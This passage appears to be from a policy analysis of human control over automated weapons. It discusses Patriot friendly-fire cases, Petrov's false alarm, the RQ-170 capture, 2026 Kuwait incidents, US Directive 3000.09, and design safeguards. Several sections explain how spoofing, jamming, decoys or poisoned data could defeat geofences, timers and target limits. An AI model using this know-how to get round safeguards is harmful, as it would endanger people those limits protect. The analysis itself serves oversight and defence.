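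The next safeguard was identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a battery sends a radio challenge and a friendly aircraft automatically replies with a code. The Tornado should have answered in two ways, and each failed for a different reason:

- **Mode 4**, which is encrypted, got no reply from the Tornado. The inquiry thought the likeliest cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. Ground staff had tested the equipment before the engines started, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to any challenge during the flight.
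- **Mode 1**, which is unencrypted, was in use by every coalition aircraft, but the battery had not loaded the codes.

That left the decision to the Patriot crew, who had about a minute to make it. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, with more focus on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

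Because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They therefore lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown them the object was friendly. The British inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. According to Scharre, the battery was in a mode that required human approval to fire, and the operator gave it.

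Some useful information did not come from equipment. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times for *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the coalition controlled the sky so completely that any aircraft over Iraq was almost by definition American or British. Anti-radiation missiles normally come from aircraft, so an Iraqi one was also unlikely. Coyle was speaking in an interview, though, and it is harder to reason this way with only one minute before a missile seems about to hit.

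The two governments emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and found that the crew had followed the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British inquiry listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The air marshal who reviewed the inquiry recommended that every aircraft test its IFF with a ground controller after take-off. That check would probably have revealed the fault while there was still far more than a minute to respond.

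### The F/A-18

On March 25, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had targeted it (FlightGlobal, 2004). The pilot believed the radar belonged to an enemy missile battery. The strike destroyed the radar but killed nobody.

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Hawley believes they wanted a second look before the system could fire. The second friendly aircraft was shot down under this arrangement on April 2, in a sequence that he and Scharre reconstruct:

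1. The batteries' computers stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. Only the standby setting on the launchers kept them from firing.
2. A ballistic missile appeared on the display, but there was no missile. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference. Scharre adds that the coalition may have caused it by setting up its own radars in an unusual arrangement.
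3. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters, the tactical director, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare.
4. The computers already had permission to fire at ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
5. The interceptor switched on its own radar seeker near the expected target. It found a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

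The last step is partly conjecture. Hawley thinks the fighter was in the wrong place at the wrong time, while Scharre writes that Army investigators never established why the interceptor homed in on it.

Because of the standby order, the ordinary command "ready" amounted to "fire" while the computer was in automatic mode. The tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure, and so gave the command that launched the interceptor without realising that it was a decision to attack.

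The crew still had a chance to abort the interceptor in flight. An Army board found that the tactical director had enough evidence to do so and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's finding hindsight bias. He doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had fired at the F/A-18, because their screens had shown them a ballistic missile.

### Two shootdowns in 11 engagements

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriot batteries engaged all nine, eight successfully and one probably so. They also engaged two friendly aircraft, so two of the 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. Army investigators called this rate unacceptable.

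Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, with one shootdown for every 20,500. About 60 Patriot batteries were in the field, and several might observe each flight, so the panel put the possible encounters in the millions, and by this measure fatal errors were very rare.

Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even with a tiny error rate, friendly aircraft made up a large share of the targets. The table shows what would happen at different error rates if batteries fired at everything the computer classified as a missile.

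| Friendly sorties misclassified | Friendly aircraft attacked | Enemy missiles attacked | Share of attacks on friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 20,500 (the actual number of shootdowns) | 2 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |

If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and everything else had stayed the same, two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements, and crews who trusted the computer would have been right to do so. The Defense Science Board similarly describes the largely automatic procedures as suited to heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the war that took place. How far an operator should trust an alert depends on how good the machine is and also on what is in the sky, which an accuracy figure from testing does not include.

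The panel also found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and that batteries could not share information well enough. It warned that the data were often too limited to establish the exact causes of the three incidents. Its full report is classified.

### Did human control prevent more shootdowns?

Scharre acknowledges that people were in control of both engagements, but argues that they kept isolated mistakes from turning into mass friendly fire by quickly regaining control and halting the system. He suggests that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down far more aircraft, because the conditions behind the Tornado shootdown would probably have recurred.

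People intervened after each shootdown, and a system that nobody could reach would have carried on. But the correction took two attempts over about ten days. The standby order issued after the Tornado was shot down left the batteries in automatic mode, and that combination led to the second shootdown.

The second attempt was much blunter. The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, withdrew their authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more interceptors during the invasion. Hawley points out that permission often takes too long to get while a ballistic missile is in flight, so the decision effectively stopped Patriot from defending against them. The restriction would have prevented mistaken launches, but Iraq launched no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody learned how much it would have weakened the defence.

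It is also unclear how many shootdowns the interventions prevented. The Tornado was lost about three days into roughly 30 days of fighting. If nobody had changed anything and such accidents had continued at random at the same rate, there would have been about nine more. That estimate is based on one accident, which would be compatible with any number from less than one to about 33.

That calculation covers only the value of stopping the system after a mistake. Estimating the value of approval before each shot would require knowing how often crews had rejected false targets, and none of the published accounts gives a number. Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training, which suggests that they did not reliably reject false targets. Hawley considers an automated system with a poorly trained crew to be "a de facto fully automated system".

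Scharre's claim holds for a person's power to ground a weapon over several days, but neither crew's performance in the minutes before the launch gives it much support. An army can also ground an unsupervised weapon if it learns of the first mistake. The Patriot crews' commanders learned of the mistakes because the missiles had hit their own side's aircraft.

### Were the shootdowns foreseeable?

Scharre treats the shootdowns as normal accidents, and Hawley agrees that such incidents will always be possible. But in an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned the Army about relying on automatic mode. After the war, a specialist on the investigating team told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Hawley had foreseen that crews who mostly watched a machine would trust it too much and lose the skills they needed to overrule it, though he had not predicted the particular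 false track or the order to bring launchers to ready.

*Machine Failing* (2024) looks for causes earlier, in how armed forces buy software. It argues that contractors usually write the detailed requirements first and let operators try the system only near the end, when major changes are too expensive. Hawley found that an insect landing on an early Patriot control panel could change the settings. The Army had already spent the money, so it fielded the panel anyway.

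If this is right, part of what looks like poor supervision is a design problem that replacing the crew would not solve. The argument also weakens the comparison between supervised and unsupervised weapons, because the Patriot crews' displays and training made supervision unnecessarily hard. A better-designed system might have given them a much higher chance of stopping a mistake.

Sources disagree on whether the Army has fixed the problems. Scharre wrote in 2016 that it had corrected them in both the system and the training. Hawley reported some improvements in 2017: crews were learning that the system can be wrong and were practising how to question its classifications. But he still considered their training too short and wrote that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script.

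### The RQ-170 in Iran

No enemy deceived the Patriot batteries. In the best-known case of an enemy claiming to have deceived an uncrewed aircraft, Iran captured an American RQ-170 surveillance drone in December 2011 with only minor damage to its underside.

Shepard and colleagues, who ran the White Sands experiment six months later, summarise an Iranian engineer's account. He said Iran jammed the drone's link to its American operators, which made it switch to an autopilot that relied solely on GPS to fly back to its base in Afghanistan. By his account, Iran then transmitted false GPS signals that put the drone's calculated position near its base, so it landed in Iran.

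If the account is true, it is a real case in which jamming left a drone to operate autonomously and the enemy then attacked what it relied on to do so. The operators would have known they had lost contact but not that the drone was going to the wrong place, and they could have done nothing about it.

Shepard and colleagues call the claims "highly questionable". The drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are extremely difficult to imitate. Some experts have suggested that Iran could have jammed the military signals and imitated the civil ones, if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS. This is conjecture, since the design is secret, and civil GPS would be an odd fallback for a spy drone.

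Landing the drone nearly intact would also have required fairly flat ground and the precise control that the Texas team found difficult.

The drone's good condition is the main physical evidence for the Iranian account. It makes a high-speed crash unlikely but does not show why the drone came down, since a drone with a fault might also descend under partial control and land roughly. The White Sands test is also inconclusive, because conditions there were much easier for the attacker.

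Iran had reason to exaggerate its skill, the United States had reason to keep the drone's navigation secret, and Iran has any recordings that survived on board. The evidence therefore establishes that the United States lost the drone and that Iran obtained it nearly intact, but not that anyone jammed it or sent it false signals, or that it would have accepted such signals. The case also involved no weapon, so it could at most be an example of lost control, not of an unintended engagement.

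### Stanislav Petrov

On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty, and Soviet doctrine required him to report the attack to his superiors. He reported a malfunction instead. According to Scharre, the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missile launches.

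Petrov had no better sensor to check, so he relied on general knowledge. He reasoned that a country starting a nuclear war would not begin with five missiles and leave the other side's arsenal intact, and that a new computer system was likely to have faults. Neither idea came from the satellites, so he could use them as an independent check on the warning.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much this kind of knowledge can matter. Suppose that, before looking at the details, an officer considers a false alarm ten times as likely as a real attack. He also thinks that one in five false alarms would show about five missiles, but that only one in a hundred real attacks would begin that way. Seeing five missiles then multiplies the odds of a false alarm by 20, from 10:1 to 200:1.

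Programmers could have written a rule to question warnings of small attacks, but only if they had thought of it beforehand. Petrov also had some time. Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide on a response, but a Patriot crew has much less time.

Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had decided differently, though he is often credited with saving the world. His superiors might also have doubted the warning, but relations with the United States were very tense, and some Soviet leaders feared that an upcoming NATO exercise was cover for a surprise attack. A former CIA analyst called the incident probably the most dangerous of the early 1980s.

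Even if Petrov did prevent a war, one success cannot show how reliable human judgement is. An officer who had stopped believing any warning from the new system would have made the same correct decision that night, but he would also have dismissed a real attack. To tell good judgement from habit, one would need to see how the same officers respond to both true and false warnings. Relying on a rule of thumb is also dangerous if an enemy can learn it. If American planners had known that Soviet officers dismissed warnings of small attacks, they would have had more reason to start a war with one.

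Some people in other warning centres responded differently from Petrov. *Machine Failing* describes a false American alert in 1979, when data from a training tape entered missile-warning computers at the same time as a circuit briefly failed at a ground station. The United States began retaliation measures before anyone discovered the mistake.

### Friendly fire and missed warnings in the 2026 war with Iran

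On the morning of March 2, 2026, local time, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says "Kuwaiti air defenses" hit them by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely.

Later reports point to a piloted fighter in the downing of three US F-15Es, though early reports assumed a missile battery was responsible. Three people familiar with initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot them down, according to The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*. The War Zone could not confirm this but thought it consistent with the damage to one of the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites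 its own unnamed sources, who said at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was involved. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, adds that a single fighter may have launched three missiles as Iranian drones entered Kuwaiti airspace.

By September, Congressional Research Service figures listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, as Valduga (2026) reported in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*. This confirms that friendly forces shot them down, but no official findings on the cause appear to have been published. Neither Central Command nor the press accounts mention an automated mode. The incident is therefore not evidence of a failure in an autonomous weapon.

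If the reports about the F/A-18 are right, a trained pilot attacked three allied aircraft, and nobody stopped him after the first or second. Any comparison between autonomous weapons and human crews has to include human mistakes like this one.

The Kuwaiti forces may have been quick to fire because they had just failed to stop a real attack. A source told the Journal that the forces were already on edge when their radar showed jets flying towards them, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026). Shortly before, an Iranian drone had hit an American operations centre at Port Shuaiba and killed six soldiers. An Army investigation found that radar and other defences had not detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to an Associated Press report relayed in Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026). A survivor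 has asked Congress for an independent investigation.

An operator can question a false alarm, as Petrov did, but has nothing to question when the system gives no alarm. In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that the system's clock lost precision during long runs without a restart, so the battery could not track the missile properly. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. Software engineers could have prevented the failure, but only by acting before the missile was launched.

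If commanders make it harder to fire after a mistaken shootdown, more real threats may get through, but if they make it easier after a missed threat, friendly aircraft are in more danger. An enemy can exploit this tradeoff by sending attacks that make the defenders nervous while friendly aircraft are in the air.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | What failed | Who could have noticed | When correction came | Did an enemy cause it? |
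|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missile alert, 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight for launches | The duty officer | Before any response, within minutes | No |
| Dhahran, 1991 | A clock error in the tracking software | Engineers who already knew of the fault | Too late for the 28 soldiers | No, though the missile was Iraqi |
| Tornado, 2003 | Classification, IFF and the crew's decision | The crew, in about a minute, or headquarters with better links | After the shootdown, and incompletely | No |
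| F/A-18, 2003 | A false track, and an order that fired a launcher in automatic mode | The tactical director | After the shootdown, when the Air Force withdrew authority to fire | No, probably friendly radars |
| RQ-170, 2011 | Unknown | On Iran's account, nobody | Never | Iran says so, but this is unproven |
| F-15Es, 2026 | Identification of friendly aircraft | Reportedly a fighter pilot | After all three shootdowns | No, but Iranian attacks were under way |
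| Port Shuaiba, 2026 | Detection of an incoming drone | Nobody had a warning to act on | Never | An enemy drone, but the reason radar missed it is unclear |

Petrov is the only person in the table who corrected a machine before any harm was done. He had more time than the Patriot crews and a strong reason to doubt the warning. The seven cases were chosen for their importance, so they cannot show how often people succeed in correcting machines.

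A bigger problem for studying human oversight is that people were operating or watching almost all the weapons and warning systems in the table. The RQ-170 is the only one that may have had no one able to intervene when it failed, and the evidence for its case is the least reliable. It is also the only case in which an enemy claims to have deceived the machine. The reports therefore provide considerable evidence about how supervision fails, but no well-documented unsupervised failure for comparison.

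Case reports also mostly record failures that somebody noticed. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence operators, examines the Patriot shootdowns together with the loss of three airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020. Investigators could hardly have overlooked any of these, because each destroyed an aircraft with people aboard. If the F/A-18 had been a few miles further away on April 2, 2003, the interceptor might have found no target and destroyed itself. The same false track, misunderstood order and battery in automatic mode would then have led only to a wasted missile and perhaps a line in a maintenance log.

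Successful corrections are just as easy to miss. If an operator recognizes an icon as an airliner and holds fire, the flight lands normally and there is no accident to report. An operator who wrongly rejects a real target may also leave no trace if the missile misses. Without counts of these ordinary decisions, nobody can calculate from accident reports how often supervisors catch or cause mistakes.

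## Rules, tests and built-in limits that replace the operator

When nobody can watch a weapon or reach it by radio, anything that stops a failure has to be in place before launch. An army can test the weapon against interference, limit where and for how long it operates, and program it to stop under certain conditions. US Directive 3000.09 calls for all of this, but mostly as goals, so engineers and commanders have to work out how to meet them.

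### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones. Testing, training and doctrine must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will:

- work as expected in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt and take "realistic and practicable countermeasures";
- complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further instructions from the operator;
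- be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures.

A weapon without a radio link cannot get further instructions, so it has to break off once it exceeds its limits. The directive does not explain how the weapon should detect that it has exceeded them. The weapon can rely only on its own clock, position and sensors, which the enemy may have spoofed.

The glossary also defines the duty to minimise failures narrowly, as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not avoiding all risk "by never engaging targets". The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but it assigns a senior research official to oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability.

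For weapons that use AI, the military services must aim for designs that resist "adversarial attacks and spoofing". Testers must confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the software with new data, and the service that owns a weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. These rules are a sensible response to the war in Ukraine, where some guided bombs began missing within weeks of their first success. But they can't help a weapon already in flight, and they help later weapons only if someone finds out that an earlier one failed.

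Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, surroundings or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those the officials approved. This rule seems to apply only when the weapon itself changes, so if the enemy develops a new countermeasure against an unchanged weapon, the service has only its general duty to monitor and retest.

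The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. According to the Congressional Research Service, a law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Defense Department to notify Congress of any waiver.

Some systems fall outside the directive, including unarmed drones and software that isn't part of a weapon. According to Just Security, it is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions apply to AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action, and AI in the war with Iran has automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires. An enemy who deceives that planning software could lead a person to choose the wrong target, which the weapon would then attack without exceeding any of its limits.

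### How the 2012 and 2023 texts differ

The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had an explicit rule for lost links. The 2023 version does not.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded or lost communications | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not select and attack new targets by itself | No equivalent clause |
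| Limits on an attack | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Enemies to prepare for | "Adaptive adversaries" | The same, "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| What testing and training must do | "Ensure" that the weapon meets the requirements | Provide "sufficient confidence" that it does |
| Outside interference | Unauthorised parties gaining control | Unauthorised parties interfering with the weapon's operation |
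| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not select people as targets | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels, all limited to equipment as targets |

Several of these changes make the directive better suited to electronic warfare. For instance, the newer wording about interference more clearly covers jamming that can ruin a mission without taking control of anything. "Sufficient confidence" is a weaker requirement than "ensure", but a more realistic one, since no test can guarantee how a weapon will behave against tactics an enemy has not yet used.

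Removing the lost-link clause had a limited effect. The 2012 text required designers to build semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that a lost link could not lead to a new target, but officials could approve exceptions through the senior review. Under the 2023 text, a drone intended to choose new targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode, so it normally still needs that review. But the new text drops the specific design requirement. It defines semi-autonomous weapons by what their designers intend, and leaves unintended behaviour after a lost link to the general rules on failure.

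Both versions allow terminal guidance to continue towards a target that a person has already chosen, and neither requires a drone to turn back when it loses contact.

The Pentagon played down the revision. In an official news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core of the policy "remains unchanged". Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense that the revision added clarifications and a usable review procedure, with a flowchart, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch called it "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

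The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which the president signed on June 5, 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. The deadline was September 3, but the department does not appear to have published a new text. The update is meant to keep the directive current with AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command", but the memorandum does not mention jamming or lost links. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could bring a major change in policy on autonomous warfare.

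### Timers and boundaries

Designers have several ways to limit a weapon that nobody is watching. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues, in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, include time limits, geofencing (a boundary on a digital map), remote deactivation and other fail-safes in a framework for judging risk. How well each one would withstand enemy interference depends largely on what information it uses, and remote deactivation doesn't work once the communications link is lost.

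An expiry timer stops a weapon that has been searching for too long. This reduces the damage the weapon could do, because it has fewer chances to find a wrong target and can reach less ground. A drone that flies at 100 km/h for two hours could end up anywhere within 200 km of its launch point, an area of about 126,000 square kilometres. In ten minutes it could cover about 870 square kilometres, or 1/144 of that area.

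A timer that uses the weapon's own clock is hard to attack because it needs no outside signal. If the timer relies on navigation satellites, false signals could change the weapon's time as well as its position reading. An enemy can also hide the real targets until the timer runs out. A timer does not prevent a wrong attack before then.

A drone's permission to attack can be set to expire before its fuel runs out. In Just Security's example of a swarm sent after a tank formation, the scout's report was 20 minutes old at launch. A tank driving at 40 km/h covers 13 km in that time, and it can move farther while the drones fly there. If permission lapsed five minutes after launch, drones that had not found the formation by then would have to abandon the attack instead of searching for any tanks nearby.

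Geographic boundaries are meant to contain a drone that strays or searches the wrong place, but most depend on the drone calculating its position correctly. Suppose a drone may attack only inside a square 10 km on each side, and false signals make it calculate a position 3 km north of its real one. The permitted square has in effect moved 3 km south. The drone can now attack anywhere in a 30-square-kilometre strip that its commander had ruled out, and its own records would show that it never left the square. The enemy would need 100 minutes to create this error by shifting the calculated position at 0.5 metres per second, the speed of the first drift in the yacht experiment, or 25 minutes at 2 metres per second.

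Planners can allow for small position errors by shrinking the square. A 1 km margin on every side keeps a drone inside the original boundary if its position estimate is wrong by less than 1 km. But the margin also removes 36% of the search area, and a drone with a 3 km error could still leave the boundary. Camera navigation would be a better safeguard over recognisable ground.

A jammed drone can detect that it has lost its position, but it cannot tell whether it is still inside the boundary. If it stops attacking, one jammer may protect everything in the area. If it continues on inertial sensors, its estimate of where the boundary lies becomes less accurate with every minute of flight.

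### Limits on ammunition and targets

A weapon that carries one munition can make only one wrong attack, whatever an enemy does to its software. But a fleet of 50 single-shot drones with a shared flaw could make 50 wrong attacks.

An army could reduce that number by launching the drones in groups of five and checking what each group hit before sending the next. If a second drone or another observer could see the results, at most five drones would go wrong before somebody noticed. But the delay between groups gives the enemy time to move or take cover. Small ammunition loads also make decoys more effective, because a single-shot drone is used up when it attacks one.

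Limits on target type can depend on the sensor's physics or on learned software. A seeker that detects only radar transmissions will not attack an ambulance that is not transmitting, although an enemy could put a transmitter beside a hospital. A camera drone restricted to tanks relies on its recognition model to identify them. If an altered scene or poisoned training data makes the model label a bus as a tank, the restriction no longer protects the bus.

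The directive itself uses a target limit, exempting supervised defensive weapons from senior review only if they attack equipment. This limit does not necessarily protect people. The Patriot batteries killed three airmen in 2003 while firing at what their computers had classified as missiles.

### Requiring sensors to agree

Another safeguard is to let a weapon attack only when two independent sensors agree. Suppose each sensor wrongly accepts a certain object as a target 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept it only 0.25% of the time.

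The weapon will also miss more real targets. If each sensor recognises 90% of them, both will recognise only 81%. An enemy can also stop the weapon from attacking at all by blinding either sensor. Requiring agreement is probably still worthwhile for a weapon that operates near civilians, because it makes a wrong attack harder to cause, but the weapon's users will notice the missed targets long before they notice the wrong attacks that the rule prevented.

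Sensors can also be less independent than they seem. A plywood gun with a heater inside might fool both a camera and a heat sensor. In the White Sands experiment, the drone's altimeter did not protect its height estimate, because the same calculation also used satellite velocity.

Limits can depend on each other in a similar way. Many of a drone's safeguards, such as its boundary, its map of protected sites and its route home, may use its calculated position. If three safeguards fail independently, each with a 10% chance, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if one false position defeats all three, and the enemy has a 10% chance of creating it, the chance is 10%. Blanchard and colleagues use the term "cascading" for risks in which one factor sets off others. A designer who wants redundancy should check how many separate sources of information the safeguards use.

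### Self-destruction

A drone that misses its target may lie armed in a field, and one that lands intact gives the enemy its electronics and software. Self-destruction removes both dangers. It also limits the problem of the "mad guard dog", a weapon that its own side cannot approach or recall.

A self-destruct timer does not prevent a wrong attack, and a large drone that blows itself up over a town when its timer runs out could kill people there. Disarming the warhead before the drone comes down would be safer for anyone below, but it would leave explosives and electronics for the enemy to collect.

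An enemy who learns what makes a drone destroy itself can try to trigger it. If the drone is designed to self-destruct when it leaves a set boundary, false positioning signals could make it calculate that it was outside while it was still on course. The side that launched it would see only that another drone had failed to return, and the explosion would destroy any recording that could have shown why.

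### What to do when the link drops

Designers must decide in advance what a drone will do if it loses contact with its operator. The main options differ in how much they let the drone do unsupervised and in what an enemy can achieve by jamming it.

| Rule after a lost link | What it prevents | What the enemy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | An attack that nobody can stop | Save the target by jamming, or use false signals to misdirect the return |
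| Break off and come down | The same, for a drone that cannot return | Save the target and perhaps recover the drone |
| Attack only a target a person has already chosen | A search for new targets | Confuse the tracking software, for instance with smoke or a decoy |
| Continue searching and choose targets | Nothing | Use decoys and other deceptions with no operator to notice them |

Returning to base is the most cautious rule for a drone that can do it, but it depends on navigation. Iran claims, without proof, that it captured an RQ-170 by jamming it and misdirecting its return. Whether or not this is true, an enemy can misdirect any drone that flies home by unprotected satellite signals.

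Developers have good reason to oppose an automatic abort. It would switch off terminal guidance just when the drone needs it and again make jamming an easy way to stop an attack. American policy reflects part of this argument, since its definition of minimising failure allows for "meeting mission objectives".

The case for aborting is that a mission stopped by jamming is usually a smaller loss than an attack on the wrong people. The difference depends on how often drones lose their links and how often they make errors afterwards.

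In this hypothetical example, an army launches as many drones as it needs to get 70 correct hits. Of the drones that complete their attacks, 70% hit the right target whether or not they have a link. Another 1% hit a wrong target if an operator can still intervene, or 3% if nobody can.

| Drones that lose their link | Rule | Drones launched | Expected wrong hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Continue | 100 | 1.8 |
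| 40% | Abort | 167 | 1.0 |
| 90% | Continue | 100 | 2.8 |
| 90% | Abort | 1,000 | 1.0 |

With moderate jamming, aborting cuts wrong hits by almost half but requires two-thirds more drones. That might be acceptable, especially if the drones that abort can return and fly again. With heavy jamming, the army would need ten times as many drones to prevent fewer than two wrong hits, and would be under great pressure to disable the rule. The table also leaves out the danger from one-way drones that abort. Hundreds of them would come down somewhere, still armed.

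The right rule also depends on the weapon. A ship's missile defence that stopped firing whenever the enemy jammed it would encourage the attacks it is meant to stop. Little is lost if a drone patrolling a border in a crisis turns back, and turning back could keep it from starting a war. A reasonable compromise for a strike drone in battle is to let it finish only an attack that a person has already chosen. The 2012 directive took this approach for semi-autonomous drones, but it works badly if the person chose the target using poor information or if the target has since driven into a crowded area.

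### What audits have found

The directive assigns much of the checking to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. That office oversees standards for realistic tests and judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, including against possible enemy action. It also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. The value of this work depends on whether the testers have the time, staff and equipment to imitate a capable enemy. DARPA started its SABER programme partly because researchers have rarely tested attacks on AI under battlefield conditions.

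The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's AI projects in a report of October 14, 2026. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the auditors surveyed ten officials, each working on a different weapon or tool. The projects' uses include identifying targets automatically, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way.

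Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said the project's requirements did not align with the six principles for responsible AI in the department's 2021 memo. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although the principles encourage real-time monitoring.

The answer about monitoring is the most worrying for weapons without an operator, because if nobody can watch a weapon during its mission, the army can learn about a shared flaw only by studying missions afterwards. The directive therefore requires the service that owns a weapon to arrange for monitoring, and senior reviewers must verify that a monitoring system is in place before approving an autonomous weapon for fielding.

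The survey doesn't establish that anyone broke those rules. Some of the projects were at an early stage, not all were weapons, and the principles come from a memo that is not binding in the way a directive is. Most of the officials reported taking at least initial steps to follow the principles. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate how common the gaps are. Identifying risks may be a good sign, because a team that reports none may not have looked for them. Officials' survey answers also cannot show how their systems perform against jamming, false signals or decoys.

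The Pentagon division that helps teach these principles had authority to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO reported that the department was unlikely to fill the rest. Officials on the surveyed projects said more access to people with this expertise would help them.

Meanwhile, the department wants to field weapons faster. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) describes the Autonomous Warfare Command as a response to a buying system that lags behind technology. On September 28, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approval of equipment for stopping enemy drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the memo bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates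 new risk. Approvers must issue interim or limited approvals when testing suggests the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the danger of delay alongside the danger of using the equipment.

Delay can kill people, as the drone that reached Port Shuaiba showed. The memo also covers only counter-drone equipment and does not change the rules for using it in operations. But a safety review becomes outdated when new threats appear that it did not cover. Keeping it current depends largely on whether officials treat a new enemy countermeasure as a "material change" when the equipment itself is the same.

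### How much human control to require

In a 2021 statement quoted by Blanchard and colleagues, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, recommended that states "expressly" rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons because of their indiscriminate effects. The ban would cover any weapon designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects.

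Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a matter of degree, so a ban needs a method for deciding how much unpredictability is too much. They also argue that a highly unpredictable weapon might be acceptable in some conditions if it could do almost no harm. A weapon that is predictable in tests may become unpredictable when an enemy sends it false signals. The ICRC's wording covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so it could rule out using a weapon in a heavily jammed area even if that weapon would be acceptable elsewhere.

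Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. In 2023, the UN's New Agenda for Peace called for a binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. Just Security reports that the talks have not produced one, partly because states disagree about what it would prohibit.

Definitions have let some states sound stricter than they are. In 2017, the British defence ministry defined autonomous systems as those able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and declared that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood think the definition was designed to allow that declaration, since it covers hardly anything. Britain has since softened the definition. China publicly supported a legal ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, but Hepworth and colleagues describe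 the criteria it used to define them as technologically and logically implausible. A state can support a ban based on such criteria and still field weapons that most other people would call autonomous.

The experts at the UN talks have also moved from the term "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Hepworth and colleagues, who note this change, welcome it because they think "control" suggests supervising every small action, which makes little sense once a robot can carry out broader orders. They prefer "meaningful human command", by analogy with an officer who sets goals and limits and trusts subordinates to act within them.

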